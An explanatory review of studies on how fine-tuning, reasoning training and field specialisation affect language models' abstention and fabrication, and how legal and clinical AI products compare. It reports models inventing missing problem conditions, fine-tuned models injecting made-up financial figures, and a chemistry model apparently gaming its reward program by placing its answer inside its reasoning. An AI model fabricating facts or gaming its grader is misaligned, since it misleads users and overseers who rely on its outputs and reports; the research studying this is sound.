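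A larger test of fine-tuned models found a worse trade-off between correct abstention and accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for better abstention with their starting models on the same 1,000 questions, with retrieval. For the 3-billion-weight version of Trust-Align, fine-tuning raised the rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7-billion-weight version showed a similar pattern.

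The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 395 answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 43.2% of these correctly, only slightly below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. So fine-tuning made the model abstain much more often without making it much better at picking the questions it would have got wrong. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along a trade-off between abstention and accuracy.

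Work on models' internals suggests that training could improve on this trade-off. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights leaned towards answering or abstaining just before they produced their first token. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the activity of a few internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, and reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models' internal states therefore contain information about which questions are answerable that their replies don't fully reflect. The study didn't compare training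 objectives, so it leaves open why this happens.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model can't answer

Developers who adapt a general model to a new use often fine-tune it on facts it has not learned. According to OpenAI's preprint, an early study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that hallucination rates can fall at first and then rise as this fine-tuning continues. One plausible explanation is that the model first learns what kind of answer the developer wants, and later learns to produce such answers even when nothing in its weights supports them. If so, two products fine-tuned on the same examples could differ in reliability just because one developer stopped fine-tuning earlier.

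Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, with disappointing results. On the medical questions, with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite's results hardly changed. On hard mathematics problems, with a reward of −0.5, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 21%. As a share of attempted questions, wrong answers rose from 54% to about 61%. They think the cause was too many "I don't know" examples, since about 60% of the model's answers after fine-tuning were abstentions.

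Relabelling a random 30% of the training answers as "I don't know" worked better, even though the answers were chosen without regard to which questions the model could answer. Granite then answered 35% of the mathematics problems correctly and 26% wrongly. Without any such preparation, it didn't learn to abstain on these problems through reinforcement learning. The original model had abstained on only 0.03% of them, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a response only if the model sometimes produces it. Wrong answers still fell to 34% because the model got better at mathematics, with correct answers rising to 66%. A lower hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to be cautious.

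### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the final answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing, as in an ordinary exam.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The trained models gave that reply to only 0% to 16% of these questions, depending on the model and the test set. Shi and colleagues report that refusals fell by more than 80% after training.

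One problem originally described a set of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number, which is 7. The researchers deleted the condition that the set starts at 1, which leaves several possible answers. A model trained in the standard way replaced the missing condition with an invented one, that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37.

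Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two versions of each model.

| Model | Refused unanswerable factual questions, standard → mixed training | Refused unanswerable mathematics word problems, standard → mixed training | Accuracy on the MATH-500 test, standard → mixed training |
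|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% |

The two versions differ only in a tenth of their training problems, so the comparison is strong evidence that the training mix causes the change in behaviour. The change also carried over from mathematics to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model learned much less than the others, and accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points on one set of 40 competition problems.

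The benefits may be smaller for everyday questions than the table suggests. All five tests of answerable questions were mathematical, so the researchers couldn't see whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered. Their program counted a response as a refusal only if the final answer was "I don't know", so it would have missed refusals that pointed out the missing information in other words. The blackboard example shows what a model may invent when it doesn't refuse, but Shi and colleagues didn't count such inventions separately.

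*AbstentionBench* covers more subjects, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Researchers at Meta used it to compare Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B with a reasoning model that other developers had trained from each. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions. Allowing one of them more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Doubt often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer.

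The Meta researchers also examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on sample responses and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then reduced it. Comparing the copies separates the effects of each stage, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models. But the grader that classified the responses agreed with human judgements only 88% of the time, so small differences between stages are weak evidence.

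More recent work supports this conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions fine-tuned only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, which the paper attributes to their reasoning training. They wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. Developers may therefore be able to improve abstention by changing what reasoning training rewards, without removing the training.

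Researchers disagree about whether larger models abstain more reliably. In *AbstentionBench*, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more reliably. An intervention in the same paper increased abstention on unanswerable questions with little change in accuracy on answerable ones, which suggests that the heavy losses in *DeclineCraft* are avoidable.

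Reasoning can also prevent errors. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and found one. V3 probably failed because it processes the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. A reasoning model can therefore make fewer errors than an ordinary one on problems it can work out, and more on questions that have no answer. Which of the two looks more reliable depends partly on how many questions of each kind the tester includes.

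## Do models trained for one field fabricate less in that field?

Experiments give mixed support for developers' usual expectation that a model trained further on medical or financial texts will know the field better and so fabricate less. These experiments tested models alone, without the databases that come with commercial products. Medical models hallucinated more than general ones, and a general model began to invent figures after researchers fine-tuned it on financial writing, but a chemistry model fabricated less than the general model it came from.

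The finance and chemistry studies each compared a specialised model with its own base model, so the difference between the two comes from the specialised training. The medical study compared unrelated models, which makes its result harder to interpret.

### Medicine

Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

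The study used seven tasks from a benchmark called Med-HALT. An earlier version of the study describes three of them as tests of reasoning. In one, the model sees a medical question with a randomly chosen answer presented as correct, and has to judge whether it is. In another, the model has to notice that none of the multiple-choice options is right. In the third, it has to recognise that the questions are nonsensical. The other four test recall of the medical literature. The model receives an article's title or abstract and must give its address in PubMed, the main public index of medical research, or it receives the address or index number and must give the title.

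The recall tasks come closest to testing fabrication directly. Index numbers follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised one must abstain or make one up. But a made-up number often belongs to some other real article, in which case the answer is false without being a fabrication. The tasks are also unlike ordinary use, since a doctor who wanted an article's address would search for it.

The researchers asked the models the questions in five ways. They gave the question alone, added instructions to act as a medical expert and avoid assumptions, or added the words "Let's think step by step". In the other two, they added material from a medical knowledge base or a Google search, so only the first three rely only on the model's weights. In the later version of the study, step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's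 share of hallucination-free responses from 87.6% to over 97%. Medical models such as Google's MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

The statistical test behind the main comparison treats each model as one observation, so it uses eleven data points. Seven general and four medical models form 28 pairs, and the reported test statistic, U = 27, means that the general model did better in 27 of them. If medical training made no difference, the four medical models would be equally likely to occupy any four of the eleven places in the ranking. Only four of the 330 possible arrangements are at least as lopsided as this one in either direction, which gives the reported p-value of 0.012. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't separate the effect of medical training from that of anything else the four medical models have in common.

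The medical models in the earlier version included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, which hallucinated about 60% of the time. Both were derived from LLaMA, an open model that Meta released in early 2023, while the general models from OpenAI and Google came out between May 2024 and February 2025. Newer models generally had a better baseline than older ones, so some of the gap probably reflects age. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their general models, but most were almost certainly much larger than MedAlpaca's 13 billion weights, and several had training in reasoning that the medical models lacked. MedGemma dates from 2025, so the later comparison is fairer on age, but even its largest version has only 27 billion weights.

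Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that models acquire in large-scale pretraining, rather than from narrow optimisation. In support, they report that physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, rather than to gaps in knowledge. Such classifications are difficult. In the earlier version, seven annotators with medical training labelled responses about 20 published case reports, and their average agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotators also labelled responses only from general models, so their work can't show whether medical models fail for different reasons.

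The conclusion may still be right about why large general models do well, but it doesn't show that medical training made the medical models worse. Testing that would require comparing MedGemma with the Gemma model Google built it from, using the same questions and prompts. The section on prompt wording returns to a study that compared medical models with their base models in this way.

*MedVH*, a benchmark with six types of task, found that medical image-and-text models hallucinated more than general ones, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. A hospital that chose between them on the standard tasks alone would have picked the models that hallucinated more. The medical models had been fine-tuned on small datasets. Their better scores on the standard tasks suggest that a weak grasp of medicine is not the whole explanation, at least for models that also process images.

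### Finance

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, made the kind of comparison that the medical study lacks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open general model with seven billion weights, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing based on public texts such as earnings summaries. They then trained a second version that also learned from about 500 financial questions and explanations and 2,000 calculation exercises.

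The general model and both fine-tuned versions summarised the same 240 texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. Half the texts contained absolute figures, such as sums of money. The other half didn't, though some gave percentages. A program flagged any summary containing an amount of money it couldn't find in the original text.

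| Texts | General model | After training on financial writing | After training on writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 synthetic, without absolute figures | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 real, without absolute figures | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| 80 synthetic, with absolute figures | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| 40 real, with absolute figures | 35% (detector errors) | 90% | 85% |

The rows without absolute figures are the most convincing. If a text mentions no sum of money, any sum in the summary must be invented, so the program can't mistake a real sum for an invented one. The general model invented a sum for one of these 120 texts. After training on financial writing, it did so for 116, and the second fine-tuned version did so for 108.

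The last row is less reliable. Li and Liu inspected the general model's flagged summaries and found that it had copied real figures correctly, but the program had failed to recognise them. The same fault may have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates on these excerpts. It also affects the study's summary by text length, where the rate of invented amounts is 0–9.4% for the general model and 58.8–100% for the fine-tuned ones. Nearly all of the 9.4% comes from these errors, so the true contrast is even sharper.

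One of the real excerpts, from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives a 142% rise in data-centre revenue and no amounts of money. The general model's summary kept the 142%. Both fine-tuned versions made claims that nothing in the excerpt supports. The one trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a decline in operating income. The other gave the same revenue but put growth at 11% and operating cash flow at USD 1,011 million.

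The same amounts turned up in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the other fine-tuned version. The general model never wrote either amount. Li and Liu call this template injection. They think fine-tuning taught the model that a financial summary should include revenue, growth and cash flow, so it supplied these whether or not they were in the text.

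The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries after training on financial writing. A number almost has to follow those words, and if the text being summarised contains none, the most probable one may be a figure the model learned in training. Li and Liu infer this from the repeated outputs, but they didn't trace the amounts to particular training examples.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Li and Liu trained a separate version on calculation exercises alone, and its share of answers within 1% of the right figure rose from 0% to 32% on 50 problems. But adding calculations and financial questions to the training on financial writing raised the rate of flagged summaries from 69% to 92% on texts with absolute figures. On texts without them, the rate fell from 97% to 90%.

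The second fine-tuned version had also trained on more examples, which might itself have affected the result. To check, Li and Liu trained another version on the same total number of examples, 3,500, all of financial writing. The program flagged 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained on writing, questions and calculations. Li and Liu attribute the 26-point difference to the kind of training data. But on the synthetic texts, the new version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less opportunity to invent anything. This must affect the difference, which is calculated from the 64.6%, although Li and Liu argue that it doesn't. The true effect of the kind of data is probably smaller than 26 points.

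On a five-point automatic quality scale, training on financial writing raised the model's score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and for extracting risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4, but its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two results, so a buyer could easily have missed the problem. Li and Liu suggest checking for template injection by running the model on many unrelated documents and looking for any figure that recurs in more than 10% of the outputs.

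The study used one small model, one method of fine-tuning and a small synthetic training set. Other training data would produce different templates, and a larger and more varied collection might produce far fewer. The paper also gives two figures for the second version's overall rate, 98% in the abstract and 90.8% in the results. Errors of that size are much too small to explain the rise from one summary in 120 to more than 100. The study shows that financial fine-tuning can make a model fabricate far more often, but not how often this happens in commercial development.

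### Chemistry

Chemistry allows an unusually exact test of what a model writes while reasoning. If the model states that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, software can check the molecule's structure for that arrangement of atoms. A carboxylic acid is one kind of functional group, a part of a molecule that largely determines how the molecule reacts.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, counted a functional group as fabricated if it appeared in a model's reasoning but not in the question, the model's answer or any reference answer. They gave each model 16,107 prompts asking it to describe a molecule, give one that fits a description, name the ingredients that would produce one, or design or alter one.

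They tested four released models with 8 to 24 billion weights and report that the chemistry-specialised ones fabricated substantially less than general reasoning models. Only one of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had no special training in chemistry, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. Even the best of the four fabricated about 14% of the functional groups it mentioned.

The researchers also tested one model, Chem-R, at successive stages of training with the same prompts. This is much better evidence about the effect of specialisation.

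| Stage of training | Fabricated share of functional groups mentioned |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general base model | 34.7% |
| After fine-tuning on chemistry with written reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded answers only (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also rewarded grounded reasoning | 4.3% |

Fine-tuning on chemistry reduced the fabrication rate by about a third, but then rewarding correct answers made no further difference. When asked to find a molecule from its description, Chem-R gave exactly the right one in 41% of cases. About 31% of those correct responses included at least one fabricated group, and fabrication was almost as common in them as in incorrect responses. A reward that depends only on the answer therefore does little to discourage fabricated reasoning, which is why it did not lower the rate.

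In the last stage, Li and colleagues withheld the points for a correct answer if the reasoning contained any fabricated group. They also gave points for mentioning up to five real groups and for a low overall hallucination score. Under the published formula, a response that finds the right molecule and correctly names four of its groups earns about 1.22 points. If it also names a group that isn't there, it earns about 0.74, mainly because it loses the 0.4 points for the correct answer. A reward based only on the answer would give both responses the same score.

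The fall to 4.3% came without a measurable loss of task performance, but the figure probably overstates the improvement. The program that measured the result also awarded points during training, so the model may have learned to score well on that program in particular. The program recognises only the phrasings in its rule library, and nobody measured how many claims it missed. One of the researchers checked 257 of the claims it did extract and found that 249 had been extracted correctly.

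The program also accepts a group that appears in the model's own answer, even if the answer is wrong. After the last stage of training, the model wrote its complete answer within the reasoning 22% of the time, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a shortcut, since a model that has already produced a molecule can name the groups in it and have them accepted. They ran the training only once and present it as a proof of concept.

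These fabrications also affect the final answer less than one might expect. In one test, researchers replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning of 669 correct Chem-R responses with wrong ones, and only 5.1% of the answers became incorrect. The same kind of change to the question made 41.3% incorrect. The false claims may never mislead a chemist who uses only the final molecule, but they could easily mislead one who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the molecule.

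### Why the results differ

The strength of the base model could explain much of the medical result. Kim and colleagues compared small medical models with some of the best general models available, while the chemistry study compared Chem-R with a general model of the same size, only eight billion weights. A specialised model may well fabricate less than a general model of its own size but more than a much larger one. This would matter to a buyer, who can usually choose the larger model.

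Different starting rates may help explain why financial training increased fabrication and chemistry training reduced it. Base-model strength can't explain this, because each study held the base model fixed. In the financial study, Mistral almost never invented amounts of money before fine-tuning when it summarised texts that contained none, so fine-tuning had almost no room to improve on it. In the chemistry study, Llama fabricated more than a third of the functional groups it mentioned before fine-tuning, so there was plenty of room to improve. A developer who wants to show that specialisation reduces hallucination can therefore do so more easily by choosing a task on which the base model does badly.

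The tests also differ in how often a model had to leave something out or decline to answer. For half the financial texts, a good summary had to omit all amounts of money. The general model did this, but the fine-tuned versions mostly didn't. In the chemistry tasks, the prompt always supplied a molecule, a description or other instructions, so the model rarely needed to abstain. The chemistry results therefore don't show whether Chem-R would abstain if a question gave it too little information.

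Loss of restraint may also contribute to the medical gap. In two of the Med-HALT tasks, the questions are nonsensical or have no correct option, so a model does well by not accepting the question as it stands. *MedVH* found that medical models performed better on standard tasks but hallucinated more, much as Li and Liu's fine-tuned model became better at extraction and worse at summaries. But Kim and colleagues' medians combine all seven tasks, so they don't show whether these two account for the gap, and their medical models may never have had the restraint that the general models showed. Testing this explanation would require comparing the medical models with their base models on each task.

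The best-supported explanation is that models learn whatever their training examples and rewards favour. This accounts for the loss of restraint in finance, where Li and Liu's examples showed the model how a financial summary should look but gave no explicit signal about when to leave figures out. In chemistry, rewarding correct answers left fabrication unchanged, while making the reward depend on grounded reasoning reduced it sharply. Both stages trained the model in chemistry, so specialisation alone can't explain the difference.

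This explanation also suggests that a developer could fix the financial model by adding texts without figures to the fine-tuning set, paired with summaries that contain none. Shi and colleagues mixed unanswerable problems into mathematics training for the same purpose, and this worked for most of their models. Li and Liu propose training on examples of restraint but haven't tried it. If the retrained financial model stopped inventing amounts and kept its better extraction scores, the original training examples would be at fault, not specialisation itself.

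## Do specialist products fabricate less than general assistants?

Most buyers choose between products rather than bare models. A specialist product with a good database, search and instructions could fabricate less than a general assistant, even if the specialist product's model has had no training in the field. The best evidence comes from law, where legal products in 2024 hallucinated less than a general model that had no documents to consult. In 2025, a different group of legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT with web search but was no more accurate. Comparisons of clinical products have used diagnoses and experts' ratings, which are weaker evidence about fabrication.

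### Legal products against a model without documents

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of legal AI products. They put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't choose questions based on the products' answers. The set included 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 that depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

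The researchers graded the responses by hand. Accurate responses were correct and cited documents that supported them. Incomplete responses included refusals and correct answers without a source. The researchers counted unsupported citations as hallucinations. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete responses.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
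|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates across all questions. But nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, more than twice the share for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave few complete answers because it searched only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases or statutes.

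GPT-4 hallucinated on more than a third of the questions, a larger share than any of the three products. It also answered more questions completely than either Thomson Reuters tool. Among complete answers alone, the Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Their lower hallucination rates over all questions may therefore be due in large part to the questions they didn't fully answer. However, Westlaw's tool gave only about 150 complete answers, so the significance test could have missed a moderate difference.

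GPT-4 answered without access to documents, while each product could search its vendor's documents. The comparison measures what a product's database and other additions contribute beyond a model's weights. This was a reasonable test of the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, especially for Westlaw's tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4. But a buyer can learn little from it about a general assistant that searches the web, as ChatGPT now does by default.

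The researchers also told GPT-4 to answer precisely, to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would resemble the products' firm statements with citations. Telling GPT-4 not to hedge discouraged it from declining to answer, so the instruction probably increased both correct answers and hallucinations.

The instruction to cite cases matters because the study graded a correct answer as incomplete if it cited no source, but as hallucinated if it cited the wrong one. A closed-book model has to produce every citation from its weights, so the instruction probably changed some responses from incomplete to hallucinated and others from incomplete to accurate. GPT-4 might have matched some of the products if it had been given web search and allowed to abstain, but the study didn't test this.

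Longer answers have more room for error, so length also affects the comparison between the products. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, Lexis+ AI's 219 and Ask Practical Law AI's 175. As a rough estimate, if errors were independent and equally common per word in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% at 219 words would rise to about 31% at 350 words. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length might account for a little under half of the gap. Length can't explain Ask Practical Law AI's high rate, because that product's answers were the shortest.

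Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, so the only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson objected that the researchers had used the product for an unintended purpose, and said Westlaw's tool was the right one for the work. The company then gave them access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool performed poorly. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which partly supports the company's objection, but it also hallucinated on nearly twice as many questions.

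LexisNexis (2024) cited the study as evidence that its product was ahead of its competitors', and repeated its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate, as a lawyer recounts in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). He also quotes a critic who complained that the vendors disputed the method and pointed to internal data without publishing it.

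According to the same article, the products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterward and a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters followed with a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025. The 2024 percentages don't describe these newer products. They also weren't estimates of how often the old ones failed in everyday work, because Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to be challenging.

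### Legal products against ChatGPT with web search

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law in July 2025. ChatGPT could look things up. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and another firm provided lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI.

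At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing which product it came from. Accuracy made up half of the total score, and 40% depended on whether the response cited relevant and valid law. The remaining 10% depended on whether a lawyer could pass the response on to a colleague or client without changes.

The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, with scores between 78% and 81%. ChatGPT also scored 80%. It beat the legal products' average on five of the ten question types and matched it on a sixth. The legal products scored 6 points higher on average for sources, which made up 40% of the total, so this lead added about 2.4 points to their overall scores. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

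A product can lose marks by abstaining as well as by stating something false, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean a hallucination rate of 20%.

The scores also depended on completeness, so a lawyer could lose marks for omitting a secondary point without having hallucinated. Vals AI thinks the lawyers scored lower partly because their short answers left out points that the reference answers included. They still had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

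Failures to answer complicate the comparison further. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage for three. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. When ChatGPT couldn't find them, it often answered from its training data anyway and earned partial marks. Such answers may help a lawyer who notices the warning, but they are also the most likely to contain fabrications. Vals AI didn't report how many of them were false.

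The source scores come closer to measuring fabrication, but a response could lose marks for citing a weak source, an irrelevant one, an invented one or none at all. For example, on the one question that required a 50-state survey, ChatGPT gave a correct and complete answer but cited only a handful of public sources. ChatGPT outscored the legal products on sources only in the category of questions that needed the most recent information, probably because it could search the open web.

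Vals AI concludes that access to proprietary databases makes a difference to the product. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the databases' effect. Alexi's product has been trained on case law, and Counsel Stack offers specialised models, so training may have contributed to the 6 points. The questions also specified where to look, for instance in federal case law, which may have prevented some search errors.

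Every vendor could withdraw its product before publication. This favours the vendors as a group, since a company with poor results has a reason to do so. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part once legal research became a separate report. Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were all missing. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

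The two studies have no legal product in common. Magesh and colleagues compared the market leaders with a model that had no access to documents, while Vals AI compared smaller companies' products with an assistant that could search the web. Neither study shows how Westlaw or Lexis+ AI would compare with a general assistant that can search.

### Surveys of state law

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the market leaders again, on a narrower task. Lawyers often need to know which states have a particular rule, and both Westlaw and Lexis+ AI offer tools that survey all 50 states. The researchers asked these tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand.

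The study compared the commercial tools with STARA, a research system for searching statutes, and with the best result from an earlier test of leading general models using standard retrieval.

| System | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with standard retrieval | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
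| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Both commercial tools did only somewhat better than random guessing, which would get about half the questions right. The general model with standard retrieval scored slightly higher than both.

The commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool reported a provision that wasn't in the Labor Department's tables 596 times, or on 36% of the questions. For example, it answered that Alaska could deduct overpaid food assistance from a person's unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the state's law. Lexis+ AI did this only 97 times, on 6% of the questions, but it missed 71% of the provisions that did exist. It left Alabama off its list for the same question, although Alabama law allows the deduction. A lawyer worried about invented rules would prefer Lexis+ AI, but it omits too many laws to be of much use for a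 survey.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's disputed answers, they found real provisions that the Labor Department's attorneys had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The commercial tools made too many apparent errors for the researchers to check in the same way, so those tools' true accuracy may also be higher than the table shows.

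Two other features of the study favour STARA. Some of the researchers had helped to develop it, and they had to cut most of the explanatory context for Westlaw's tool because it accepted only 300 characters per question. Westlaw's customers face the same limit, so applying it is fair in a comparison of products, though not of the underlying models.

STARA keeps track of how a legal code is organised and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model judges its relevance. Afane and colleagues' results suggest that this preparation matters more than access to the statutes, which Westlaw and LexisNexis also had. The test didn't include a current general assistant, and the earlier study of general models didn't cover recent ones, so it is unclear whether one would now beat the commercial tools by more.

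Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviews the evidence on the reliability of legal AI for New York's courts and lawyers. He concludes that the studies are too few and too different for a lawyer to predict how often a particular product will fail at a particular task. Each study covers certain products at one point in time, and none assesses how serious the errors are or how likely a lawyer is to notice them.

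### Clinical products

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared OpenEvidence, a product built for clinical questions, with three general assistants (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on questions from real clinical work. Experts rated the answers for accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, completeness and ease of verification.

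In an analysis restricted to OpenEvidence users, the product scored highest on all five measures. Its accuracy score was +34, compared with −4 for Gemini, −6 for Claude and −21 for GPT-5.5. The scores for Gemini and Claude were not clearly different from zero. OpenEvidence's largest lead over Gemini was on the quality of sources, where it scored +47 and Gemini scored −7. These users may have favoured OpenEvidence because they were familiar with its style of answer.

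An expert may mark an answer down for accuracy because it invents a drug trial, misreports a real one or gives outdated advice. The score doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The good ratings for sources and verifiability resemble the legal products' advantage in the Vals AI test. These ratings suggest that a doctor can check OpenEvidence's answers more easily, which would be useful even if it made just as many false claims.

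*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied primary care diagnosis, comparing Doctorina, a clinical product, with physicians and with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each AI system received an opening complaint in Polish and questioned a simulated patient.

Doctorina itself runs on general models from OpenAI. o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 writes the final recommendation, and smaller models handle references, translation and follow-up. The product's version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, while the researchers ran the general assistants in August 2026, using newer models. The comparison can help a clinic choose between the products as they stand, but it can't show whether Doctorina's clinical design helps, because its older models could hide any benefit. That would require testing o3 and GPT-5 outside the product.

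A diagnosis score also doesn't measure fabrication. A system can misdiagnose a patient without inventing anything, or reach the right diagnosis and then cite an article that doesn't exist. This matters especially for Doctorina, because one model conducts the consultation and a smaller one, o3-mini, supplies the references. Researchers would have to check the references separately.

### What a database improves

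A database makes it easier for a product to cite documents that exist. Afane and colleagues note that most of the more than 400 court cases worldwide involving invented citations or statutes seem to have arisen from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This fits the claim that legal products invent fewer cases. But nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepared with each kind of tool, so we can't calculate a rate for either.

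Access to real documents doesn't prevent every fabrication. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The error seemed to come from a real 1996 court decision that the search had returned. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Quotations that appear in no opinion are fabrications, even if the opinion cited is real. LLRX reports that the brief cited only real authorities and that the court didn't accept this as an excuse.

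More often, the product cites a real document for a claim the document doesn't support. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered Luther v. Locke, a real decision by another judge. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools both produce text that sounds reasonable, but the cases they cite often don't support their claims.

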